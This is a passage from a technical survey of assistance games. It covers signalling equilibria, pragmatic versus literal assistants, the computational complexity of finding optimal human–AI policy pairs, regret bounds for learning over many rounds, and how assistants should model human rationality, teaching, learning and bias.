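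An odd code can be an equilibrium even when the actions used as signals have some value of their own. In the paperclip game, suppose two paperclips mean "make staples" and two staples mean "make paperclips". The human loses a little on her own turn, but the assistant makes what she wants, and neither player gains by switching alone. This equilibrium earns about 68.28 on average, against 69.27 for the natural code. A mismatch between the players' codes reduces their earnings far more. If θ is 0.9 and the human uses the natural code while the assistant uses the reversed one, they earn 10.8, compared with 82.8 when both use the natural code.

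In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) reports a similar trade-off for a human who is still learning which options she likes. If she uses her choices purely as signals, she and the assistant can learn as well as possible, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the assistant decodes the signals wrongly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish between computing the optimal policy pair and solving the game in practice. The computation treats both players as if a designer could program them, but nobody can program the human. They left open how two independent players arrive at policies that fit together.

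*General Cooperative Inverse RL Convergence*, a technical note, gives conditions under which the players end up close to an equilibrium. The human must eventually act almost optimally, whatever the assistant does, and correcting the assistant must be worth her while whenever it keeps misjudging her reward. The note describes these conditions as very strong and the conclusion as rather weak, since the equilibrium may be a poor one.

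Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have the more ambitious goal of finding policies close to the best pair. In their many-round version of the game, unlike in the standard one, the assistant sees the reward after each round. The human works out a good pair of policies from the goals she has had so far, plays her half of it, and rarely changes it. The assistant experiments to find which response to each of her actions yields the most reward, and adapts quickly when she changes her policy. This division of roles keeps both players from switching at once.

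Over time, the players' average reward approaches or exceeds 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. A higher benchmark would run into limits on computation. Learning is slow, however. By the bounds that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove, halving the average shortfall takes roughly 16 times as many rounds. It takes only about 4 times as many if the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human announce a change and specify the assistant's new policy. Both results require the human to run a planning algorithm for both players, which is demanding, and to have goals that do not depend on what happened in earlier rounds.

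### One round of reasoning about each other

Another way to choose between codes is to start from the literal meaning of the human's actions and let each player reason about the other from there. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify games in which a single round of this is enough. They use four levels of reasoning:

- **Level 0** is an expert human, who acts as if she were alone.
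- **Level 1** is a literal assistant, which interprets her actions as those of a level 0 human.
- **Level 2** is a pedagogic human, who predicts how a level 1 assistant will respond to each action and chooses with that in mind.
- **Level 3** is a pragmatic assistant, which interprets her actions as those of a level 2 human.

The real assistant works at level 3 and simulates the other levels in order to decide what to do.

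In one example, a human and an assistant build a shape out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The human places a third block and then the assistant places a fourth, each either at the side or on top. The human wants one of two shapes. The low shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1.

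| Placement of the two new blocks | Reward if she wants the low shape | Reward if she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| both at the side | 2 | 0 |
| one at the side, one on top | 0 | 2 |
| both on top | −2 | 0 |

Suppose that she wants the low shape, and let b be the assistant's initial belief that she does. She puts her block at the side. A literal assistant reasons that an expert who wanted the low shape would certainly do this, while an expert who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time, because either order suits her. By Bayes' rule, its belief in the low shape becomes

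b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

This is the highest belief she can produce, and assuming she is more rational would not raise it, because the formula already assumes a perfect expert. The assistant builds the low shape only if its belief is above ½, which requires b to be above ⅓. If b is 0.2, the assistant completes the tall shape whatever she does. If she puts her block at the side, its belief rises only to ⅓, so it puts its own block on top. If she puts her block on top, it becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and puts its own block at the side.

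The next two levels remove this limit. The pedagogic human expects the literal assistant to be noisily rational, so she allows for the chance that it will misplace its block. With b at 0.2 and the assistant's β at 1, the literal assistant puts its block at the side 34% of the time after she puts hers there. After she puts hers on top, it puts its own on top only 12% of the time, because it is sure of the tall shape.

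If she wants the tall shape, starting at the side therefore earns 2 × 0.66 = 1.32 on average, and starting on top earns 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, so she starts on top. If she wants the low shape, starting at the side earns 0.68 and starting on top earns −0.24, so she starts at the side. An expert who wanted the tall shape had no reason to prefer either order, but a pedagogic human prefers to start on top, so each shape now has its own first move.

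A pragmatic assistant can therefore take a block at the side to mean the low shape, even if it thought this shape very unlikely beforehand. It becomes certain only if it assumes the human is perfectly rational. In the same example, its belief in the low shape rises from 20% to 31% if it assumes her β is 1, to 71% if it assumes 5, and to 95% if it assumes 10. With a β of 1, it would still build the wrong shape.

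The result also depends on the imagined literal assistant making mistakes. If it never made any, a human who wanted the tall shape would earn 2 from either opening and have no reason to prefer one. As the imagined assistant becomes more reliable, her preference weakens, and the pragmatic assistant must assume she is more rational to draw the same conclusion. When b is below ⅓, the β it must assume for her grows exponentially with the imagined assistant's β.

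Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal policy pair in what they call action-separable games, which meet two conditions. First, the pedagogic human's best actions for each goal must differ from her best actions for every other goal. Second, after she has signalled her goal to the assistant, the players must still be able to earn as much reward as if the assistant had known the goal from the start. The policy pair is optimal because the players earn as much as a fully informed team would, and no pair of policies can do better than that.

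The conditions exclude many games. They require at least as many human actions as goals, but the paperclip game has three actions and infinitely many values of θ. Signalling in that game also lowers the human's reward, for example by 0.02 at θ = 0.49. In the coding task, giving an example lowers the reward by 0.5. Lazarski and Fisac leave games where one action is best for several goals to future work.

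Their tests were calculations for the block-building task over a range of initial beliefs and values of β, with no human participants. The literal assistant's belief levelled off at 2b/(1 + b), as the formula predicts. The pragmatic assistant's belief passed ½ and approached certainty as the assumed β rose, even when it started at 1%.

Lazarski and Fisac call the pragmatic assistant corrigible, meaning that the human can get it to build either shape, whatever it believed at the start. This is a narrower sense than accepting being switched off. But she has to know which opening move to use. Suppose that b is 0.2 and correct, and that the human is an ordinary expert who does not teach. When she wants the tall shape, she will start at the side half the time, and a fully confident pragmatic assistant will then build the low one. Overall, it will build the right shape 60% of the time, compared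 with 80% for a literal assistant, which always builds the tall shape here. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue for literal assistants because of this kind of risk. Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant at least lets the human determine the outcome. A person who wants the low shape cannot get it from the literal assistant, however well she understands how it works.

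## Computing the best pair of strategies

The optimal policy pair is useful to know, even though nobody can program the human to play her half. It gives an upper limit on the reward any assistant could earn in the game, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it might help train people to be better teachers. Finding it is difficult because even small games have an enormous number of possible pairs.

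### Two agents with different information

An assistance game is a kind of decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, a problem in which several agents share one reward but each sees only part of what is going on. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) proved that finding the best policies for a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, even with only two agents. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest of those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time.

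It follows that no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. In the worst case, the time needed most likely grows doubly exponentially, for example as 2^(2ⁿ), which is about 4 billion when n is 5 and about 18 billion billion when n is 6. Problems with a single agent are easier. Exact algorithms for a POMDP take exponential time in the worst case, and an MDP takes only polynomial time. (These results assume that the game has fewer steps than states.)

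The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether a square floor of a given size can be covered with a few types of square tile, given rules about which types may lie next to each other. The game picks two squares of the floor at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square without knowing which square the other agent was shown. They lose 1 if the two answers could not belong to the same legal tiling, and nothing otherwise. To be sure of losing nothing, both agents must follow the same legal tiling of the entire floor. Picking two squares from a floor of about a trillion takes only 80 coin flips, so a game with a short description can require policies with a trillion entries.

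Cooperative games are hard to solve when each agent must act without knowing what the other has seen. In an assistance game, though, both players see the state and each other's actions. The assistant knows nothing that the human does not, and the human's only private information is her goal, θ, which she learns at the start and which never changes.

### One imagined coordinator

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this fact to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker. Their method comes from control theory. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis developed it in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) for controllers that share some of their information. An imaginary coordinator sees only the information that all the controllers have, and gives each controller a rule for turning its private information into an action.

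Nayyar and colleagues show the advantage with a small example. Two controllers see a common signal, and each also sees a private signal. Every signal is 0 or 1, and each controller chooses between two actions. A strategy must give an action for each of the four combinations of signals a controller can see, so each controller has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, which makes 256 pairs. A coordinator who has already seen the common signal only has to choose a rule for how each controller responds to its private signal. Each controller has four such rules, which makes 16 pairs. The coordinator can search these 16 pairs separately for each value of the common signal, and so has to evaluate 32 pairs instead of 256.

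In an assistance game, the coordinator sees the state and all past actions but not θ. The assistant has no private information, so the coordinator picks the assistant's action directly. For the human, the coordinator picks a decision rule, which assigns an action to every possible θ. The coordinator then sees which action she takes, updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule, and issues the next instructions.

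The programmer in the coding task has one of two goals, and for each she can include an example in her request or leave it out, so there are four decision rules. The coordinator picks the rule that earns 9.8, under which the programmer includes an example only if she wants a sorted list.

Because the coordinator can change both policies at once, it does not get stuck at an inferior equilibrium. A common shortcut, which gives each player in turn the best response to the other until neither can improve, can get stuck at one. Nayyar and colleagues note that this procedure does not, in general, find the best pair. If it started with programmers who always include an example and an assistant that would ask about a missing one, it would stop at that pair, at 9.5.

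The coordinator's problem is equivalent to the original game. In any policy pair, once everything that both players have seen so far is fixed, the human's policy is a rule that assigns an action to each θ, and a coordinator could issue that rule. Conversely, the coordinator's instructions depend only on what both players see, so each player can work them out without a coordinator. Both conversions preserve the expected reward, so the coordinator's best strategy gives an optimal policy pair.

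In an assistance game, the coordinator's hidden state is the pair (s, θ), which has |S| × |Θ| possible values. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include each agent's history of private observations, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time.

### What the assistant has to remember

In any POMDP, the best action depends on the past only through the current belief. The coordinator sees exactly what the assistant sees, so the two have the same belief about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that there is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant's action depends only on the current state and its belief. The human's action depends on these two things and on θ. Statisticians call a summary that loses nothing relevant a sufficient statistic. With six possible goals, the assistant can replace a history of a thousand steps with the current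 state and five probabilities. (The sixth follows, because they add up to 1.)

An assistant that remembers only its belief about θ loses nothing if the human plays her half of the optimal pair, but with a real person it may need to remember more. Suppose that a programmer stops including examples for the rest of the week if the assistant ignores one. To interpret a missing example, the assistant must then remember whether it has ignored one, which its belief about θ does not record. Nayyar and colleagues point out more generally that if one controller uses the whole shared history, the others may need it too.

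### A shorter search

The coordinator has few hidden states but a great many actions. At each step it chooses one of |Aᴴ|^|Θ| decision rules for the human and one of |Aᴬ| actions for the assistant, so the number of combinations is

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴬ|.

If the human and the assistant have three actions each and there are six possible goals, there are 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 ways to choose a human action for each goal and one action for the assistant. Each additional goal triples this number, so ten goals give 177,147.

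Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to search over the assistant's 3 actions alone and still find the best pair. They start from value iteration, a standard method that uses conditional plans to solve a POMDP backwards from the last step. A plan σ specifies the assistant's action now, aᴬ, and a further plan v(aᴴ) to follow after each action aᴴ the human might take. In a kitchen, the plan might be to add meat now, then add bread if the human adds bread, or tomatoes if she adds tomatoes. For each state and goal, the algorithm stores the plan's value, V_σ(s, θ).

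If the human had a fixed policy, the value of a plan would be

V_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ × sum over aᴴ of P(aᴴ | s, θ) × E[V_v(aᴴ)(s′, θ)].

Here s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the states that could follow from both players' actions. This is the Bellman update, which calculates a plan's value from the values of the plans that come one step later.

In the game, P(aᴴ | s, θ) is not fixed, because the human chooses her action with the assistant's response in mind. This looks circular. But the algorithm works backwards, so by the time it evaluates σ it has already calculated the value of every plan that could follow. The human also knows θ. The algorithm can therefore work out what each action is worth to her:

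Q(aᴴ) = E[V_v(aᴴ)(s′, θ)].

A rational human takes the action with the highest Q, so the weighted sum becomes a maximum:

V_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ × max over aᴴ of E[V_v(aᴴ)(s′, θ)].

The algorithm applies this modified update to every plan, state and goal. It discards plans that are not the best under any belief, then moves back one time step. When it reaches the start of the game, it picks the plan with the highest average value under the prior. Malik and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state and θ. If the reward also depends on the actions, as in the coding task, it goes inside the maximum.

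The shortcut still finds the optimum because each plan fixes the assistant's response to every human action. With those responses fixed, what the human would do under one goal does not affect her reward under another, so the algorithm can build her best decision rule by finding the best action for each goal separately. With six goals and three actions, it evaluates 18 goal-action pairs instead of 729 rules. Her rule does affect what her actions reveal about her goal, and therefore which responses are best, but the algorithm accounts for this by comparing plans with different responses.

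In the coding task, the search now covers what the assistant does when a request has no example. If a request has an example, the assistant follows it.

| Response to a request without an example | Programmer's best choice if she wants the original order | Programmer's best choice if she wants a sorted list | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| write the order-keeping version | no example (10) | example (9.5) | 9.8 |
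| write the sorted version | example (9.5) | no example (10) | 9.7 |
| ask | example (9.5) | example (9.5) | 9.5 |

The best plan earns 9.8, the same as the coordinator's best choice, and the algorithm never has to list the programmer's decision rules.

Malik and colleagues prove that the modified update cuts the time and memory for one step of value iteration by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|. The number of plans can still grow very quickly. If the human and the AI have three actions each, there are 3 plans for the last step, 3 × 3³ = 81 for the last two, and about 1.6 million for the last three, before the algorithm discards any. With four actions each, the numbers are 4, 1,024 and about 4.4 trillion. The modified update therefore handles many goals much better than many actions.

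The algorithm can also handle a human who makes mistakes. Instead of taking the maximum over her actions, it averages over them, using any probabilities that depend on their Q-values, such as those of a noisily rational human. Fisac and colleagues' earlier method also allowed for noise, but it used a grid of approximate beliefs and did not guarantee the best policy.

### The cooking game

Malik and colleagues tested the update on a cooking game. In each round, both players add one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. They earn 1 if they make exactly the dish the human wants, and 0 otherwise. The assistant starts out treating every recipe as equally likely, and the human cannot name the one she wants. With two ingredients, each player has three actions, so the version with six recipes has 2,187 combinations.

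| Recipes | Combinations for the coordinator | Time with the standard update | Time with the modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With a third ingredient added, the modified update took five seconds, while the standard one had not finished after two hours. The computer had 16 gigabytes of memory.

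They also built the update into two approximate methods for larger games. One of these, point-based value iteration, calculates values only for a sample of beliefs. With five ingredients and an hour to run, the standard version found no plan that earned anything, but the modified version earned the maximum with five, six and seven ingredients. The largest game they solved had about 10 billion states. Since these 2018 results, neural-network methods have handled games with far more goals, though without a guarantee of finding the best pair.

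In the solutions, the human teaches the assistant the goal, though nobody programmed this in. In one version, a sandwich takes one meat and two bread, and a soup takes one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. The assistant begins by adding meat. In the optimal pair, a human who wants soup adds tomatoes at the same time, and a human who wants a sandwich does nothing. Waiting doesn't delay the meal, as it would for someone cooking alone, because the two players can each add bread in the second round and finish the sandwich as early as they would have finished the soup.

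Malik and colleagues compared this with an IRL pair, made up of an expert human and a literal assistant. A human who wants soup then starts with any of the three ingredients, and one who wants a sandwich starts with meat or bread, choosing at random. If she adds bread, the assistant's belief in the sandwich rises only from 50% to

(½) / (½ + ⅓) = 60%.

Across games with different numbers of recipes, the IRL pair made the wrong dish up to half the time, while the optimal pair always made the right one. But both players in the optimal pair follow the computed code, and a person who has never learned it may not think to wait when they want a sandwich.

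### Learning the strategies over many rounds

Value iteration computes both policies before the game starts. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study players who must learn their policies by playing, and give the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee for this setting. In each of T rounds, the human sees that round's goal θ and takes one action. The assistant sees her action and responds with an action, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. With three actions each and six goals, there are 3⁶ = 729 human policies and 3³ = 27 assistant policies, which makes 19,683 pairs. The number of pairs grows exponentially with the number of goals and the number of human actions.

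They measure success by assistance regret:

α × (total reward of the best fixed policy pair) − (total reward the players earned).

The best fixed pair is the one that, in hindsight, would have earned the most over the T rounds. Regret is measured against α times that total, where α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the best pair would have earned 900 over 1,000 rounds and the players earned 600. Their regret is 300 if α = 1, but −31 if α = 1 − 1/e (about 0.63), because the standard falls to 569. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

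Once the assistant's policy is fixed, the human only has to pick the best action for her goal. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this fact, as the modified Bellman update does, to avoid searching all the pairs. The assistant's policy works like a menu. Each item is a human action together with the assistant's response to it, and the menu's value for a given θ is the value of its best item.

Suppose the human has a remote control with two buttons, the assistant can set the lights in three ways, and there are six equally likely goals. Setting A suits goals 1, 2, 3 and 4, setting B suits 1, 2 and 5, and setting C suits 3, 4 and 6. If neither button has a setting yet, assigning B to one of them serves three goals. If one button already gives A, assigning B to the other serves only one more, goal 5. A function with such diminishing returns is called submodular, so the problem is to maximise a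 submodular function under the constraint that each button has only one setting.

The constraint still makes the best menu hard to find. An algorithm that starts with the most useful setting picks A and then serves only five goals, whichever setting it adds next, even though B and C together serve all six. But submodularity allows a fast algorithm to guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible reward.

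The algorithm first considers fractional menus, in which a button can hold shares of several settings. This makes the problem smooth enough for standard learning methods. It then picks one setting for each button at random, in proportion to the shares. This step can lose value. Suppose there are k buttons, and that the only setting that suits some goal has a share of 1/k on each. The shares add up to 1, so the fractional menu counts the goal as fully served. If the algorithm drew a setting for each button independently, it would leave the right setting off every button with probability

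(1 − 1/k)ᵏ.

This is 25% for two buttons and approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as the number of buttons grows. The menu therefore keeps at least 1 − 1/e of its fractional value on average. The paper's drawing method has the same guarantee.

### How fast the players learn

The human uses this algorithm to plan for both players, and switches to a new pair only about √T times in T rounds. The assistant, which runs a separate learning algorithm for each of her actions, has to catch up after every switch. Its total loss from catching up grows roughly as the square root of T times the number of switches:

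√(T × √T) = T^(3/4).

This is the growth rate of the regret, with α = 1 − 1/e, when the players agree on nothing beforehand.

They can reduce it to about √T by agreeing in advance on a code for the assistant's policies and on a random sequence of actions that serves as an alarm. When the human switches, she plays the alarm and then the code for the new policy. With three actions each and a million rounds, the alarm takes 26 actions and the code takes 3. She ignores her own goals during those 29 rounds. The alarm has to be this long so that it is very unlikely to occur by accident.

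No algorithm can improve on √T regret by more than logarithmic factors. Even if the human has only one action, the assistant has to learn from its rewards which response works best, and this alone can cause about √T regret. Nobody yet knows whether players can reach this rate without agreeing on a code.

These rates describe how the bounds grow with the number of rounds, T, but the guarantees can take a very long time to become meaningful. With three actions each and every unstated constant set to 1, the T^(3/4) bound guarantees nothing until the players have met more than ten billion times. The √T bound needs millions of rounds. Both are worst-case bounds, so actual players could learn much faster. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also acknowledge that the bounds may overstate the effect of the number of actions.

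### Why 63% is the limit

The remote control is an example of the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose k sets from a collection so that together they cover as many items as possible. The number of buttons determines k, the settings are the sets, and the goals are the items. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some k sets cover every item from collections in which no k sets cover noticeably more than 1 − 1/e of the items.

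Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that a better learning algorithm would solve this problem. They turn the collection into a game like the remote control, draw the goals at random, and let the algorithm play. If k sets can cover everything, an algorithm that guaranteed more than 63% would have a good chance of producing a menu that serves more than 63% of the goals. If they cannot, no such menu exists, so the test never wrongly reports that they can.

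RP is the class of problems that a fast randomised test of this kind can solve. A better algorithm would therefore imply RP = NP, meaning that such tests exist for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists think this is false. If they are right, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the best reward with regret that grows more slowly than T and only polynomially with the size of the game.

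This is a worst-case limit, and many games are easier. In the proof, the human's actions serve only as signals, and there are fewer signals than goals. If she had a different button for each goal, the assistant could learn what each button means. The result is also consistent with the method of Malik and colleagues, which finds the best pair but can take exponential time.

### Consequences that last

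In the many-round model, no state carries over from one round to the next. If the assistant deletes a file in one round, the file is back in the next. The model therefore cannot represent lasting consequences, such as a broken vase or a pie crust that keeps three fillings possible. Each player also acts only once per goal, so the assistant cannot ask a question and wait for the answer. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues mention longer interactions with a fixed goal as a possible extension. Value iteration already covers long interactions and lasting consequences, but only in games small enough for it to finish.

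The guarantees also require the whole sequence of goals to be fixed before play begins, even if nobody knows it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that some such restriction is necessary. Their example has three goals and two signals, and the players earn 1 if the assistant names the right goal. An opponent who knows the players' algorithms and everything they have done so far picks each new goal. The players have more than an even chance with a goal only if the assistant responds to some signal with that goal more than half the time. This can be true of only one goal per signal, and there are only two signals, so the opponent can always pick a goal for which the players' chance is at most ½. A fixed pair of strategies that ignored the rarest goal would have been right at least ⅔ of the time. With α = 1, the regret therefore grows by at least ⅙ per round, however long the players learn.

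With three goals, the players could still meet the 63% standard, because 63% of ⅔ is only 0.42. With five goals and four signals, the best fixed pair is right at least 80% of the time, and 63% of that is just over ½, so the opponent can keep the players from meeting this standard too.

People do not choose their goals to frustrate an assistant, so the proof does not show that learning fails with them. But an assistant's behaviour does affect their goals. For example, a programmer who has received sorted lists for a month may come to prefer them. To extend the guarantees to her, researchers would need an assumption about how the assistant's behaviour changes what she wants.

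## Choosing a model of the human

An assistant can learn from a person's actions only if it has a model of how she chooses them, which the designer has to supply. Models differ in how much the assistant can learn from each action and in what goes wrong when the model does not fit the person.

### Rational and noisily rational humans

The simplest model is a perfectly rational human, who always takes the best action for her goal. An assistant with this model learns quickly, because each action rules out every goal that some other action would have served better. But the human's mistakes rule out goals too, and after two of them there may be no goal left. Bayes' rule then requires dividing zero by zero, so this failure is at least easy to notice.

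The noisily rational model avoids this, though the assistant then needs more evidence. Random slips cancel out over time, but mistakes that always go in the same direction do not. Suppose the person who always reaches for the jar at the front of the shelf prefers tea, but that jar holds coffee. If the assistant assumes a β of 1 and a difference in value of 1, it goes from 50% to more than 99.99% sure that she prefers coffee after ten mornings. It sees no sign of its error, because each morning seems to confirm the last.

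*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. People commonly underestimate how long a task will take. The noisily rational model leaves out this tendency, so an assistant that uses it cannot tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier than she did or even later.

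*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tests a partial remedy, estimating β separately for each type of feedback. A low β makes the assistant give that type of feedback less weight but does not indicate the direction of the errors. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained Minecraft assistants with eight different human models, the models that treat people as rational or noisily rational produced the worst assistants.

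### Humans who teach

An assistant that expects to be taught learns more from each action if the human does teach. Malik and colleagues tested what happens when the assistant's expectation is wrong. In their cooking game, with three ingredients and four recipes, they paired each type of assistant with each type of simulated human and counted how often the pair made the right dish.

| The human's actual behaviour | Pragmatic assistant that expects a rational human | Pragmatic assistant that expects a noisily rational human | Literal assistant that expects a rational human | Literal assistant that expects a noisily rational human | Average |
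|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| teaches, rational | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 94% |
| teaches, noisily rational | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| does not teach, rational | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| does not teach, noisily rational | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% | 41% |

How the human behaved mattered far more than how the assistant modelled the human. When the human taught, a literal assistant that expected a rational human did as well as the pragmatic assistants. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger test that added other kinds of error, including a habit of waiting. Teaching made the team more robust to the human's mistakes. But these teachers all knew the computed code, which real people would not.

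Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot in which 12 people cooked with a pragmatic and a literal assistant on a screen. They told the participants which assistant was designed on the assumption that people would teach it. The two assistants did about equally well with two, three or four possible recipes, but the pragmatic one did clearly better with five. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. Many participants said they had behaved much the same with both. One said she had picked ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This suggests that some people teach without much prompting, although ten of the participants had a technical background and each dish took only two steps.

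### The case for a literal assistant

A designer often cannot know whether a particular user will teach. Milli and Dragan therefore ask whether it is worse to interpret a teacher literally or to interpret an ordinary person as a teacher.

In their example, an assistant watches someone walk to a destination and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a person who does not teach uses either half the time, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is fine. Suppose the person stays on the pavement, and the assistant started at 50%. A literal assistant now puts the probability that grass is forbidden at

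1 / (1 + ½) ≈ 67%,

while a pragmatic assistant is certain of it.

To see how this difference can reduce reward, suppose that crossing the grass adds 4 to the reward if it is allowed and does serious damage if it is not, and that asking subtracts 1. After seeing the person on the pavement, the literal assistant asks, because a one-in-three chance of gaining 4 is worth more than the 1 it loses by asking. The pragmatic assistant goes round without asking. Their average rewards are as follows.

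| | The human teaches | The human does not teach |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic assistant | 2 | 1 |
| Literal assistant | 1.5 | 1.25 |

Milli and Dragan prove that these four pairs never come out in a different order, apart from ties, in any game where the players share a reward. The proof has three steps:

- The pragmatic assistant is the best response to a teacher, so with a teacher it does at least as well as the literal one (2 ≥ 1.5).
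- A teacher adapts to the literal assistant, so with that assistant she does at least as well as someone who does not teach (1.5 ≥ 1.25).
- The literal assistant is the best response to someone who does not teach, so with her it does at least as well as the pragmatic one (1.25 ≥ 1).

Reading a teacher literally (1.5) is therefore never worse than reading an ordinary person as a teacher (1).

The theorem is not enough to decide which assistant to build, because the two mistakes involve different users, and the designer can choose the assistant but not the user. In the grass example, the pragmatic assistant does better on average if more than a third of users teach.

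Milli and Dragan's evidence from real people is stronger. They used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal. Each of the three colours was either harmless or took away points. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would see their route before crossing a different grid, and that they would earn the learner's points too. The assistant had to infer from a route which colours were harmful.

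As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic assistant did worse with people who were not teaching than the literal assistant did with people who were teaching. The literal assistant also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant. In simulations with ideal teachers, however, the pragmatic assistant had done better.

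One reason is that people vary. The literal model described 30% of the would-be teachers better than the pedagogic model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. This variation explains only part of the result, since at 90% the pragmatic assistant would still have been more accurate than the literal one. The real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

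A more accurate model of people does not necessarily solve this. A version of the coding task can illustrate a numerical example from Milli and Dragan. Of nine programmers, three want the original order and six want a sorted list. In each group, two thirds state what they want and one third send a vague request. An assistant that knows these rates learns nothing from a vague request. If it starts with a 50% probability that the programmer wants a sorted list, it stays at 50%, even though two of the three vague requests come from people who want one. If the assistant instead wrongly believes that people who want a sorted list are vague two thirds of the time, it raises the probability to 67%, which is correct. The worse model of people gives the better inference because its error happens to cancel an error in the prior, which should have been 67%. Correcting only one of the two errors would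 therefore make the inference worse.

Lazarski and Fisac argue that a pragmatic assistant gives the human more control even if its model of her is wrong, because it responds more to what she does. But this also means it can read too much into her actions. In the grass example, it infers a message from a walk on the pavement that may have meant nothing. The extra control is probably worth more when the person can see the assistant's mistakes and adjust. Someone who uses the same assistant every day can do this, unlike the people in the tile experiment.

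### Humans who are still learning what they like

In the assistive multi-armed bandit of Chan and colleagues, the human does not yet know her own goal. In each round, she requests one of several options whose average rewards neither player knows. The assistant sees her request and picks either that option or another, and she then sees the reward, but the assistant never does.

If the human already knew what she liked and only made random slips, helping her would be easy. The assistant could give her whatever she had requested most often, and the total expected loss from its mistakes would stay finite however long it helped her. The same policy can fail badly with someone who is still learning what she likes. Suppose she knows that tea is fairly good but has never tried coffee, which would please her more on most days. If her first cup of coffee is bad, she may ask for tea from then on. After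 a long run of requests for tea, an assistant that assumes she knows her own taste never brings coffee again.

An assistant that knows she is learning can do better. Chan and colleagues prove that it can eventually settle on the best option as long as she most often requests the option with the best record so far. The assistant follows her most common request but occasionally serves each of the other options, less and less often. This gives her the experience she needs to form an accurate opinion.

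People who learn well on their own are not always the easiest to help. Someone who repeats a choice after a good result and switches after a bad one keeps returning to poor options on her own. But the assistant can infer from her next request exactly how the last round went, at least if results are simply good or bad. It can then choose as well as if it had seen every reward itself.

Chan and colleagues tested this on simulated humans in a task with four options and 50 rounds. Each good result added 1 to the total reward. The table gives the average change in total reward compared with no assistance.

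| How the human learns | Assistant with the correct model | Assistant that assumes she already knows what she likes | Assistant that assumes she mostly picks the best option so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| mostly picks the best option so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| repeats after a good result, switches after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| picks each option as often as she believes it to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
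| favours options that could still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

The assistant that ignored learning was worse than no assistant for all but one kind of learner. For three of the five, its estimate of her preferences was worse after five requests than before it had seen any. Assuming the wrong kind of learning could also do harm, although the assistant in the last column helped all four imperfect learners. The near-optimal learner was worse off even with the correct model because the training method found only approximately optimal assistants, whereas an ideal one would have left her alone. These humans were all standard algorithms, and Chan and colleagues call for research on how real people learn what they like.

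A person may also know what she wants but still be learning how to do it. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) models such a learner as noisily rational, with a β that rises with her skill. The AI coach estimates her skill from her behaviour and decides how much to correct her controls. In a study of simulated drone racing with 33 people, lap times fell by an average of 28% after 40 minutes with this coach, compared with 11% and 6% for two other coaching methods. The learner wants to do well now, with whatever help she can get, while the coach's reward depends on how well she would do alone. Because their rewards differ, this is not an assistance game.

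### Humans with biases

Some mistakes follow a pattern that a designer can build into the model. Shah and colleagues describe several:

- **Inconsistency over time.** Many people would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day comes, some of them take the $100. A person who does not foresee such temptations gives in to them, and one who does may take a long detour to avoid them.
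- **Misjudged probabilities.** An overconfident person takes a short, risky route because she underestimates the chance of an accident. An underconfident one takes needless detours.
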